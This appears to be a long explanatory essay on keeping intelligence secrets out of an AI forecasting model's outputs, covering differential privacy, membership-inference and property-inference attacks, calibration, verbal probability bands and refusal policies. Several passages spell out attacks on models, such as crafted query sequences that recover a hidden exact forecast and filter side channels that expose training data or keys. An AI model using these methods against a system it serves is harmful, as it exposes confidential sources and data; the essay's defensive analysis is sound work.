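A ministry can't block every attack on its forecasting model individually, because it doesn't know what an adversary will ask. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one unit of data can affect what the ministry releases. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to the method, that this limit holds even against attacks that were unknown at the time of release. The method suits a secret contained in one record, such as an officer's debriefing, but is a much weaker defence for a secret that twenty reports support.

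### The guarantee in numbers

Let M be a procedure that turns data into something the ministry releases, such as a trained model or a forecast. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If the protected unit is one report, adding or removing a report can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The procedure has to involve chance. A model that always forecasts 50% with a certain report and 29% without it fails for every ε, because someone who knew all the other reports could tell from the forecast whether the ministry had this one.

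Set δ to zero for now, and suppose an adversary thinks there is a 10% chance that the officer's debriefing is in the training data. Those are odds of 1 to 9. If ε is 1, nothing the adversary sees can raise the odds above 2.72 to 9, which is a probability of 23%, or push the probability below 4%. (This assumes that the debriefing's presence says nothing about which other reports are in the data, an assumption that often fails for intelligence.)

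The definition also limits membership attacks such as LiRA, which in its best test detected 7.4% of training records at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Under a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record, no attack could have detected more than 0.27% at that rate.

| ε for one record | Largest change in the odds | A 10% belief can rise to | Most records an attack can detect with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
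| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 11% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 23% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 45% | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148-fold | 94% | 15% |
| 10 | 22,000-fold | 99.96% | over 99.9% |

Developers often use values at the bottom of this table. In *From One Query to Many*, a survey of systems that retrieve private documents, Zhang (2026) found that three of the five systems compared ran their main tests at about ε = 10. None of the papers justified that value by what a real deployment would need. At ε = 10, membership attacks on two of the systems had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But the guarantee would have allowed an AUC of up to 0.99995, so these results are evidence only about those systems and attacks, and a cleverer attack might do far better.

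A sensible value for the allowance δ is much smaller than one divided by the number of records. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the ministry could pick one of its million reports at random and publish it in full. This procedure would satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0, because each report has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposure.

### How private training works

The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary training. At each training step, the developer takes a batch of examples and computes each one's gradient, which is the adjustment to the model's weights based on that example. DP-SGD clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length, so that even a very surprising report can't move the weights further than the limit. The developer then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise, scaled to the same limit, before changing the weights.

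Each of these steps reveals a little about the examples in its batch, so the developer also keeps a running total of the privacy loss. Choosing each batch at random keeps this total lower, because an adversary doesn't know which steps used a given report, and most steps didn't use it.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe how Google used this method to train a language model with a billion weights from scratch. They split 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) into sequences of 1,024 and updated the model 100,000 times, using a batch of about 518,000 sequences each time. A given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch. The privacy guarantee for the whole training run was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a sequence was in the training data could become at most 45% sure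 of it from the model.

The batches have to be very large because the noise is the same size however many examples a batch contains. If the clipping limit is 1, the noise Google added across a billion weights has a total length of about 19,000. The combined gradients of 518,000 sequences can exceed that if enough of them point the same way, but those of 5,000 intelligence reports can't. A ministry could reduce the noise by fine-tuning only a small fraction of the weights, though it would still have far less data than Google to hide each report in.

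Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma recited its training text. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, but every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy sometimes did. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences a model is most likely to memorize. A test for recited text also can't show whether a model's forecasts reveal confidential data.

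### Choosing the unit

An ε is meaningful only when the privacy unit, the unit of data it protects, is specified. Ponomareva and colleagues call the choice of unit paramount and single out text as a difficult case. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence, about two pages of print. A forty-page intelligence report would fill about twenty sequences, and an informer might have contributed to fifty reports.

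A guarantee for one unit extends to several, but it weakens quickly. If each report has (ε, δ), then a group of k reports has

kε and δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

Suppose twenty reports contain the same fact and each has ε = 1. The group's ε is 20, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 485 million, so a 10% belief could become a near certainty. If each report has δ = 10⁻⁶, the group's δ is about 282. Because no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee provides no protection once δ reaches 1, which happens by the fifteenth report. Zhang gives a medical example in which a patient has twenty records, each protected at ε = 10, so the patient's own ε is 200. If each of those records has δ = 10⁻⁴, the guarantee provides no protection for a patient with just two.

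The same arithmetic applies to VaultGemma. Sinha and colleagues state that each copy of a repeated training sequence counts as a separate unit. Google sampled some documents up to seven times. A short document that ended up in seven sequences has an ε of 14, which allows the odds to change more than a million-fold. Because the guarantee covers sequences, a fact mentioned in many different documents is not protected as such.

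A developer can instead make the person the unit of protection, by limiting the combined effect of everything that comes from one source. That would give the officer a guarantee however many debriefings there were. But as Zhang notes, the developer needs to know which documents belong to whom, and many collections have no such list. An intelligence agency usually has one, but may be very reluctant to give it to the people who train its models. Replacing names with code numbers would help, as long as someone checks that a source with two numbers is counted as one person.

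### A secret that many reports share

Group guarantees are upper bounds. The real leakage may be far lower, but some releases leak almost as much as the bound allows. Suppose the ministry publishes the number of its reports that mention cancelled leave, after adding random noise that averages about 1 in size. One report can change the true count by at most 1, so with the right kind of noise the publication has ε = 1 for each report. Suppose also that an order to seize the island would produce twenty such reports, and that there would be none without an order. The published figure will then be near 20 if there is an order and near 0 if there isn't. If a reader takes any figure above 10 to mean that there is an order, they will raise a false alarm about once in every 44,000 times that there is none.

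In this example, the ministry has protected every report but still given away the order. The method is working as designed, because researchers created differential privacy to let people learn what is true of a whole data set without learning about its individual members. The guide by Ponomareva and colleagues covers making artificial data that keeps the overall trends of real data. That is useful to a hospital, but the overall trend may be exactly what the ministry needs to keep secret.

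Cynthia Dwork, who helped devise differential privacy, has long illustrated its purpose with a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to charge a smoker more. The study has harmed the smoker, but it would have reached the same conclusion whether or not the smoker took part, so the harm doesn't count as a breach of privacy. Statisticians had once hoped for a stronger guarantee, that a database would reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet that standard, as Fredrikson and colleagues recount in the warfarin study.

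If other reports describe the same order, the naval officer may be in the same position as the smoker. Differential privacy for the officer's reports would then mean only that the forecast and the resulting hunt for an informer would have been much the same if the officer had said nothing.

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala disputed the popular claim that differential privacy needs no assumptions about where the data came from. Their examples, from social networks and a census, involve related records or previously published exact statistics. In such cases, removing one person's record does not remove the evidence that the person took part. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) traces the later debate, in which Kifer and Machanavajjhala wrote that differential privacy "assumes independence between records". *Inferential Privacy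 Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) describes the gap as part of the design, since the method measures what people lose by contributing their own data and leaves out what others can infer about them from related data.

Both sides are partly right. The inequality that defines differential privacy holds for any data. But using it to limit how much someone's beliefs can change, such as the rise from 10% to 23%, requires an assumption about how the records are related. Intelligence reports on the same operation are related almost by definition, because the operation caused them.

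The ministry could try to solve this by treating everything in the data that depends on the order as a single unit to hide. That amounts to the cap on the odds that Xu and Zhao studied, and it makes forecasts less useful to about the same degree. With ε = 1, a calibrated forecast of a seizure would have to stay between about 4.4% and 10.1%.

How much of a shared secret leaks in practice depends on the model and the training. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and repeated some facts more often than others. Without differential privacy, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 copies in each pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts even with 60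 copies. The group guarantee for 60 copies at ε = 13 allows almost any amount of learning, so the real leakage was far below the bound.

That result is somewhat reassuring for a ministry with twenty reports, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the experiment had only five facts at each level of repetition. VaultGemma was trained with a stricter ε of 2, but on billions of sequences, and it did learn facts. It correctly answers 11% of the questions in a standard trivia test, and Ramesh and colleagues found that 43% of its claims about recent AI products were correct. The figure was 28% for a larger model from 2019, whose training data could not have covered most of those products. Better training methods may explain some of the difference, but at least some of it very likely comes from VaultGemma's training data.

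### What the noise costs

The warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues is still the clearest demonstration of the harm that privacy protection can do, because they measured that harm in patients' health. They retrained their dose models with differential privacy at several values of ε and repeated their attack, which infers patients' genes. At ε = 1 or less, the attack worked no better on patients in the training data than on others, and it beat simple guessing by only about 5 percentage points on the gene VKORC1. At ε = 20, it worked nearly as well as it did against a model trained without differential privacy.

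The researchers then simulated a clinical trial. Each simulated patient started warfarin on the usual fixed dose, a dose from the ordinary model, or a dose from a private one. Over 90 simulated days, doctors tested the patient's blood and corrected the dose, and the researchers calculated the risk of a stroke, bleeding or death. At ε = 5 or less, the private models did worse than the fixed dose, raising patients' risk by as much as 26%. Clear benefits appeared only at ε = 20 or more, where there was little privacy left.

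The fixed dose uses no patient's data, so it is the equivalent of the public baseline for a forecast. A differentially private model that does worse than the baseline is pointless, since the ministry could publish the baseline and reveal none of its confidential data.

Some of the same researchers later found that the poor results came largely from the method of adding noise. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018) trained the dose model on the same data with a method that adds noise only to the finished model. The resulting model was almost as accurate as one trained without differential privacy, even at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the best version had an average squared error of 1.8, versus 22.6 for the older method.

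The attack on patients' genes also improved. At ε = 0.2, it identified the VKORC1 genotype of 45% of patients when the model was trained with the new method, and 35% when it was trained with the old one, which was no better than always guessing the most common genotype. Wu and colleagues measured this on patients whose records they had kept out of training. Both models had the same formal guarantee, but the new one had learned more accurately how the gene affects the dose, and the attack relied on that relationship.

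Wu and colleagues explain that differential privacy is a property of the learning process, while the attack uses the trained model. If the most accurate possible model would reveal patients' genes, a training method will reveal more of them as it gets closer to that model, however private the process. Training on more data also makes the model reveal more, because less noise is needed to hide each record. When Wu and colleagues increased the training data at a fixed ε of 0.5, the model's error fell and the attack's success rose from 36% to 40%.

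If the ministry hires better engineers or collects more reports, its forecasts will improve at the same ε, and readers will learn more about the order from them. An official who sees only the unchanged ε on a certificate would have no reason to suspect that the forecasts now reveal more.

Differential privacy also lowers the performance of language models. Sinha and colleagues compare the performance of VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On a trivia test, VaultGemma answers 11% of the questions correctly, while a non-private Gemma model of the same size answers 40%.

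Ramesh and colleagues looked at fine-tuning, which is closer to what an agency would do. They took GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI products and related subjects, most of them too new for the model to know. They then had it write articles on the same subjects and checked each claim against the original:

| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
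|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 38% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 34% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 32% | 54% |

At ε = 8, the model learned nothing measurable about AI products from fine-tuning, even though ε = 8 is already a weak guarantee (see the table above). The differences are small, and an automatic checker made most of the judgements, but people who read a sample also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

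The private models made wrong statements about things they had failed to learn, instead of leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues think this happens partly because the noise spreads a model's probability over more of the possible next words. They didn't test forecasts, but if the noise had a similar effect there, a forecast that should be 6% might rise to 15% or 20%, and readers could mistake the increase for a sign that the model had secret knowledge.

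### Publishing one forecast after another

If the ministry trains a model with differential privacy and never uses the reports again, it can publish as many forecasts from that model as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee. The forecasts depend on the reports only through the model, so they can't reveal more than the model itself would. This property, called post-processing, holds for any calculation on a differentially private result that doesn't use the original data again.

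Retraining does use the data again, so privacy losses add up. If the ministry retrains every month at ε = 1 and includes the officer's debriefing each time, the debriefing's total for the year is 12, enough to change the odds by a factor of about 160,000. More careful accounting can lower the total slightly when each loss is small. For a hundred answers at ε = 1 each, Zhang reports that the best general method lowers the total from 100 to 83.5, in return for a tiny δ. At ε = 2 each, it lowers the total only from 200 to 199.6.

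Another approach, private prediction, adds noise to each answer without changing the training or the library of documents. A common version splits the documents into groups, has the model answer once from each group and publishes a noisy summary of the answers. Suppose the ministry divides its reports into 100 groups and averages the 100 forecast probabilities of a seizure. One report affects only one group, so it can move the average by at most one percentage point. Adding noise of about one point then gives ε = 1.

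The scheme loses the combined evidence that makes secret reports worth having. The three reports on leave, fuel and landing-craft crews raise the forecast to 50% only when one model reads them all. If they fall into three different groups, each of those groups forecasts 14% and the other 97 stay at 6%, so the average is 6.2%, and the noise hides the 0.2-point rise.

A series of forecasts makes the problem worse, since each answer now uses up some privacy. To keep the year's total at ε = 1, the ministry would have to spread it over twelve monthly forecasts and add about 12 percentage points of noise to each. No one could use a forecast of 6% that might as easily have come out at 18%. (Rounding the figure afterwards would neither strengthen nor weaken the formal guarantee.)

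Zhang describes two ways around the running total. One gives each document its own budget and stops using the document once enough questions have drawn on it. This caps the total however many questions people ask, but the most useful documents are used up first. If each document can be used only once, one that is needed for one question in a hundred has even odds of lasting about 70 questions. One that is needed for one question in four will probably be used up within three. This is a problem for monthly forecasts about one island, which would need the same reports every time.

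The other way is to create a set of artificial documents once, with differential privacy, and answer every question from that set. The total privacy loss never grows, because everything afterwards is post-processing. But any detail missing from the artificial documents can't be recovered, and they would probably omit a fact that only three reports support.

Zhang concludes that a reported ε is meaningful only if its author also specifies the protected unit, the number of answers it covers and everything an outsider can see. If a forecasting system shows users the reports behind its answer, no value of ε can describe the protection those reports have, because a report can appear on the screen only if it is in the library. Even a list of titles could identify a report.

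### Hiding bets in a market

Prediction markets face a similar problem because each trade changes a published probability. In *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016) wanted to let employees bet honestly in a company's internal market, for instance against their own team's project, without their colleagues finding out. An intelligence agency might want the same for analysts who know different secrets.

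When everybody bets only once, making each person's payout partly random is a workable way to protect bettors' forecasts. At ε = 1, one person's stated forecast can change the probability that anyone else receives a given payout by a factor of at most about 2.7, and expected profits fall to about 63% of what they would be without the added randomness.

Continuous trading is much harder to protect. Many such markets use an automated market maker, a program that is always available to trade and sets the price by a formula based on the number of shares people have bought so far. Anyone who watches the price can calculate the exact size of every trade. The program may lose money, but the formula caps the loss at a fixed amount.

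To hide the trades, the program could add noise to the number of shares before it calculates the price. But traders can make money from the noise. A trader who believes the right price is 50 cents can buy whenever noise pushes the price below that and sell whenever it pushes the price above. Each trade has an expected profit at the program's expense. If the noise stays large, the program's losses grow without limit, so it has to reduce the noise as trading goes on, which makes the trades less well hidden.

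Cummings and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. They assume that each trade has a maximum size and that the program's noise doesn't depend on the trade it is meant to hide. If the program's expected loss is limited, e^ε must grow faster than linearly with the number of trades, so a privacy guarantee that starts out strong becomes useless in a busy market. The proof leaves open whether e^ε could grow as the square of the number of trades, but Cummings and colleagues doubt that such a guarantee would be much use.

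The theorem would apply to an agency that ran a market of this kind among its analysts and let others see the price. It doesn't apply to a ministry that only publishes forecasts, because the ministry doesn't have to pay people who spot the noise in them. The theorem also depends on trading continuing indefinitely. An earlier design for a private market avoids this problem by fixing the number of trades in advance, so the operator can work out how much noise each one needs. A ministry that adds noise to its forecasts can similarly decide, before it publishes the first one, how many it will ever draw from the same reports.

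## Does rounding, altering or withholding forecasts help?

Adding noise to forecasts makes them less accurate, so a ministry may prefer simpler measures. It could correct the model's overconfidence, publish words instead of percentages, change the sensitive answers, or withhold them.

### Overconfidence exposes records

Membership attacks such as LiRA exploit models' overconfidence about their training data. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) worked out how the attacker's success depends on that overconfidence. They assume the attacker has a record, knows its correct label and can query the model once.

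Suppose the true probability of the correct label is 50%. Models trained without the record give the label 50% on average, and models trained with the record give it 60%. The relative calibration error is then 0.2, because 60 is a fifth more than 50. The larger this error, the easier it is to tell the two groups of models apart. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematical model, if the error is zero, both groups produce the same distribution of answers and the attacker can only guess.

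The attack is also weaker when the outcome is hard to predict, which should help a ministry that forecasts wars. Scarce training data weaken it too, because models trained on different small samples disagree and the attacker can't tell what to expect. This seems to contradict the tests on household electricity use, where attacks did worse as the data grew. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues held overconfidence fixed while they varied uncertainty. In practice, a model trained on little data tends to be more overconfident, so a ministry shouldn't count on a small collection for protection.

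Releasing less detail helps too. In simulations with ten possible labels, attackers did best when they saw every label's probability, less well when they saw only the correct label's probability, and worst when they saw only a list of the labels whose probability was above a threshold. Releasing only one probability doesn't protect a yes-or-no forecast, because anyone who knows the chance of a seizure also knows the chance of no seizure. The simulations used a formula that the researchers had checked against image classifiers, and didn't include forecasts of events.

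A good public record does not show that a model will keep a debriefing confidential, because the record covers new events, and the overconfidence that exposes a debriefing concerns material the model has already seen. The ministry's correction has to make the model treat old and new material alike. A conversion table that turns every 70% into 60% won't help, because an attacker can apply the same table to imitation models and tell the two groups apart as easily as before.

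Even then, calibration protects the officer's debriefing but exposes the order to seize the island. Readers raise their probability that the order exists from 3% to 54% only because they trust the ministry's 50% forecast. If events that the ministry called 50% likely happened only 20% of the time, readers who knew this would treat the forecast as 20% and put the probability of the order at 19%. The ministry would hardly want to protect the order this way, because its own officials would be relying on the same bad forecasts.

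### Seven terms for probability

US intelligence analysts already use a coarse scale. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203, sets out seven bands of probability. The right-hand column below applies the bands to the island, using the same assumptions that turned a 50% forecast into a 54% belief in the order.

| Term | Forecast | Reader's belief in the order |
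|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0–2% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 2–19% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 19–48% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 48–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–88% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 88–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | can't occur in this example |

A forecast given as one of seven verbal terms can carry at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, compared with 6.66 bits for a whole percentage. But a reader who sees "roughly even chance" still raises their estimate of the order's likelihood from 3% to between 48% and 60%.

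Rounding does hide smaller movements. "Very unlikely" covers both the public baseline of 6% and a forecast of 19%, so the ministry could come to think an order was 19% likely and still publish the same term as a forecaster who had only public information.

Replacing percentages with verbal terms hides nothing from readers who know that the ministry's forecast is always either 4% or 50%, as in the earlier example of 23 months. They can read "almost no chance" as 4% and "roughly even chance" as 50%. A change of term can also reveal the forecast more exactly than either term alone. If a forecast rises slowly and "unlikely" replaces "very unlikely" one month, readers know it has just passed 20%.

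### Getting the exact figure back

An adversary who can question the model directly has better methods. Suppose the model answers only in the seven terms, and its exact forecast that the island will be seized is 52%. The adversary asks for the chance that the island is seized and that a random number between 1 and 100 is 87 or lower. That chance is 0.87 × 52%, or 45.2%, so the model answers "roughly even chance". With 86, the chance is 44.7%, which is below the 45% cutoff, and the answer becomes "unlikely". The adversary can then work out that the forecast lies between 51.7% and 52.3%. Finding the number at which the answer changes takes only about five questions.

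Ordinary questions can serve the same purpose if the language model can't do such sums reliably or the ministry refuses questions about random numbers. An adversary could ask for the chance of a seizure by February 10, February 20, March 1 and so on, and note the date at which the answer changes from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Zhu and colleagues describe earlier membership attacks on models that return only a label, in which the attacker alters the input slightly and checks whether the label changes.

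Inconsistent answers also help the adversary. Suppose that rewording a question shifts the model's forecast at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the forecasts centre on 50%, about 16% of the answers will be "unlikely" and 16% "likely". If they centre on 47%, about 34% will be "unlikely" and 5% "likely". An adversary could tell the two cases apart by asking the question a hundred ways and counting the answers. Someone who sees only one published term a month can't do this.

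### What coarser forecasts cost

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, and rounded each one to the middle of its probability band. They then compared Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The table shows how much the average score worsened for everyone and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

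| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three equal bands | 12% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31% | 562% |

The percentage losses look large because the superforecasters' errors were small to begin with, and rounding reduced accuracy far more on some questions than on others. With three bands, the superforecasters' median loss was 55%. ICD 203's bands do less damage than bands of equal width because they are narrow near 0% and 100%, where good forecasters often have reason to place their forecasts.

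A model trained on secret reports should resemble the superforecasters more than the average volunteer, so rounding would probably reduce its accuracy by more than 0.7%. Even so, rounding to the official scale loses little accuracy. That should worry a security officer, because if rounding keeps nearly all of the accuracy that comes from secrets, it also keeps the corresponding leak.

Broader bands protect the data better but make the forecasts less informative. With three equal bands, a forecast of 50% still puts the probability of the order between 35% and 73%. With two, the ministry could describe anything under 50% as "unlikely" and so hide an order that it thought was about as likely as not. But its published forecasts would then seldom differ from what everyone already believed.

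*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former analyst, proposes four probability bands to make the scale easier to use, not to protect secrets. The writer recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the official scale. One band, "possible", runs from 30% to 50%. In the island example, a forecast of "possible" would put the probability of the order between 31% and 54%.

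### Retraining a model to give a chosen answer

A developer can also change what the model produces. In June 2026 Huang and colleagues published a defence against the attacks they had demonstrated with PropInfer, which estimate the share of female patients in a model's training data from the text it writes. The defence retrains the finished model until the share of women among the patients it invents matches a target the developer has chosen, in this case 50%.

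The researchers tried two standard training methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model writes a batch of texts and the developer labels each patient as male or female. The developer then pairs texts about women with texts about men and trains the model to prefer those about whichever sex is below its target share. In each round of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes 500 texts and the developer rewards those that would bring the share of women closer to the target. Training stops once the share is within 3 percentage points of the target.

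The table shows the attackers' average error, in percentage points, against Llama-1 models trained to write whole medical conversations. Always guessing 50% gives an error of about 13 points. The last column shows a score for how closely the model's medical answers match doctors' replies, with a maximum of 1.

| Defence | Counting patients | Counting words | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
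| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |
| Discarding data until half the patients are female | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |

Both kinds of retraining defeated the simple attack without visibly reducing quality. They only partly stopped the attacker who counts words, because they change how many patients are women without fully changing the vocabulary that goes with each sex. Discarding data stopped both attacks here, but it requires training the model again from the original records, and it cut accuracy on a second task, medical calculations, from 37% to 35%. DPO took less than half an hour on two graphics processors, and GRPO took two to five hours, typically on four.

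Reworded prompts weakened the protection. Across four openings that the developers hadn't used in retraining, the counting attack's error averaged 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defence. The attack extracted more information with openings that set a scene, such as a patient walking into a clinic, than with simple rephrasings of the original greeting. GRPO also gave little protection for the medical calculations, raising the attacker's error only from 1.0 to 1.2 points.

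A ministry could use the method on a model that drafts reports. If four in ten of its training reports concern the island, retraining could make the model write about the island one time in ten, and an ally counting the drafts would misjudge the ministry's priorities. The ministry would have to choose in advance which property to hide, and check that retraining hadn't changed the model's forecasts. Huang and colleagues didn't test forecasts or calibration.

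Retraining a model to change its forecasts can make its medical advice worse. For example, training it to give a 6% chance of a seizure when its data support 50% would make the forecast less accurate and remove what the reports contributed. A developer can change the share of women among imaginary patients without making the advice worse, because that share has no correct value.

Altering forecasts only when there is something to hide doesn't even keep the secret. Suppose the ministry publishes 4% in ordinary months, but in one month out of 23 it replaces its forecast of 50% with the public 6%. Readers will eventually notice that events it calls 6% likely happen half the time, and will then read 6% as 50%. Publishing 4% every month would prevent this, because the forecast would no longer depend on the secret. But in the dangerous month, the expected logarithmic penalty would be 2.35 bits,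 compared with 1 bit for publishing 50%. ODNI requires US analysts to make the most accurate judgements they can and to express them as clearly and precisely as possible, so a deliberately false forecast would break the standard that the seven bands come from.

### Delay, and forecasts without reasons

A ministry that won't publish a false forecast can delay publishing its real one. Delay helps most when similar evidence becomes public in the meantime. If newspapers report the landing craft and the public baseline rises to 40%, a forecast of 50% raises readers' odds of a seizure only 1.5-fold, compared with nearly 16-fold before the reports.

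A forecast is also much less useful after a three-month delay. The volunteers in Friedman and colleagues' data made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so with that delay the average forecast would have come out after its question had closed. ODNI's standard requires analysis to reach its customers in time for them to act on it. A ministry can meet that requirement by giving its own officials the forecast at once and everyone else a late copy, as long as those officials don't pass it on.

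Delaying a forecast protects the informer less than it protects the operation. If the ministry waits until April and then publishes a forecast of 50% dated January, the neighbouring government learns that somebody in the ministry probably knew of its plans in January, and it can start looking for the source. If forecasts normally appear after a week and the one about the island takes a month, the delay itself will make readers wonder what was in it.

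Leaving out the reasoning protects details such as which port the reports describe and who wrote them. It can also keep readers unsure which secret moved the forecast, since 50% might reflect an order or a leader's illness. But it doesn't reduce what they learn from the figure itself, which is all that the calculations about the island have used so far.

Cleared officials need the explanation behind a forecast. Under ODNI's standard, analysts should describe their sources, explain their uncertainty and make clear how new information changed a judgement. Much of the same information would help an outsider work out what the ministry has just learned. It is therefore sensible to give officials a version with the explanation and the public a version without it, though the public version will then contain an unexplained jump from 6% to 50%.

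### When a refusal is an answer

Whether refusing to forecast is safe depends on when the ministry refuses. Suppose it publishes its forecast in the 22 months when the forecast is 4%, and refuses in the one month when it is 50%. Readers who know this policy can infer the 50% from the refusal, so the probability they assign to the order rises to 54%, just as it would if the ministry had published the number.

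The ministry could refuse in some ordinary months too, chosen at random, so that a refusal might mean nothing:

| Ordinary months with a refusal | All months with a refusal | Chance of a seizure, given a refusal | Belief in the order, given a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 17% |
| 50% | 52% | 8% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 6% | 3% |

A ministry has to refuse more than half the time to bring readers' belief in the order down to 5%. Their belief stays unchanged only if the ministry always refuses.

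Software filters have the same weakness. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. An attacker can try to make the system output a particular passage, and if the filter blocks it, the passage was in the training data. This made membership inference nearly perfect. The researchers used it to find the exact date when the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ended. They also recovered private cryptographic keys from a public language model's training set. The attack works even if the model hasn't memorised the keys, because the filter compares outputs with the training text itself. A filter that blocked any forecast influenced by a secret report would likewise reveal to users which questions the secret reports cover.

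Database researchers faced this problem long before language models. Suppose a personnel database gives the combined age of three officers as 90, and someone then asks for the age of the oldest. If the database refuses only when the answer would reveal an individual's age, a refusal shows that all three are 30. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2014), in *Denials leak information*, propose basing refusals only on the questions so far and the answers already given. The database would then refuse the question about the oldest officer whatever the ages were, because the answer might reveal someone's age. The person asking could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing new from it.

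Public bodies apply a similar rule to requests for information. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, advises that an authority may "neither confirm nor deny" holding something even when it holds nothing, because the phrase would amount to an admission if authorities used it only when they held something. In one case the ICO cites, the Greater London Authority refused to say whether the mayor had an official car. In another, the Cabinet Office wouldn't say whether its national security planners held information on climate change, because the answer would have shown how much priority they gave it. The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* is stricter, requiring an authority to give this response every time someone requests a certain type of information, whether or not it holds any.

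The ministry's equivalent is a list of subjects on which it never publishes forecasts, fixed before it sees what its reports contain. If the list includes military action by any neighbouring state, a refusal to discuss the island leaves belief in the order at 3%. The ministry can't add a subject after a worrying report arrives or drop one when things look calm, because either change would hint at what the reports contain. A broad list is safer than a narrow one, since naming a single island would show that the ministry is paying attention to it.

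The drawback of refusing listed subjects is that the ministry publishes nothing on the questions where its reports are most valuable. The list must also cover the consequences of each subject. Suppose the ministry refuses all military questions but still forecasts transport disruption, and a reader thinks the island's airport is 95% likely to close by the end of March if there is a seizure and 1% likely otherwise. A 48% forecast for the closure then implies a 50% chance of a seizure, which brings the reader's belief in the order back to 54%.

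## What release rules do security agencies already have?

US intelligence agencies already have rules on what they may release. Officials wrote most of these rules for documents, which a reviewer can check for names, dates and places. A forecast of 50% contains none of these, so how well a rule works for forecasts depends largely on whether it covers what readers can infer from a number.

### When is a number classified?

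The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how the US government classifies information. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the system. The order defines information as "any knowledge that can be communicated or documentary material", which plainly includes a probability.

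Only officials with written authority can classify something for the first time. The government must own, produce or control the information, and it must concern a listed subject, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also expect its release to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The 50% easily meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what readers could infer, and the order offers no method for judging that. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, the official must leave it unclassified. (The agency can still choose not to publish it.)

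Other staff apply existing classifications, which is called derivative classification. Anyone who restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", must carry the original marking to the new document. An analyst who reads a Secret report of the order to seize the island and then writes "they have ordered a landing" must mark that sentence Secret.

There is a good case that the 50% forecast is also the report in new form, since it lets a reader raise the probability of the order from 3% to 54%. But a derivative classifier working from several sources has to list them, and it is hard to tell which training documents produced a fine-tuned model's forecast. There may also be no report of the order to restate. If the model combined separate reports on leave, fuel and landing-craft crews, its forecast points to a conclusion that no official has yet considered classifying. Someone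 with original classification authority would then have to notice the problem and decide whether to classify the conclusion.

### Forecasts that are harmless one at a time

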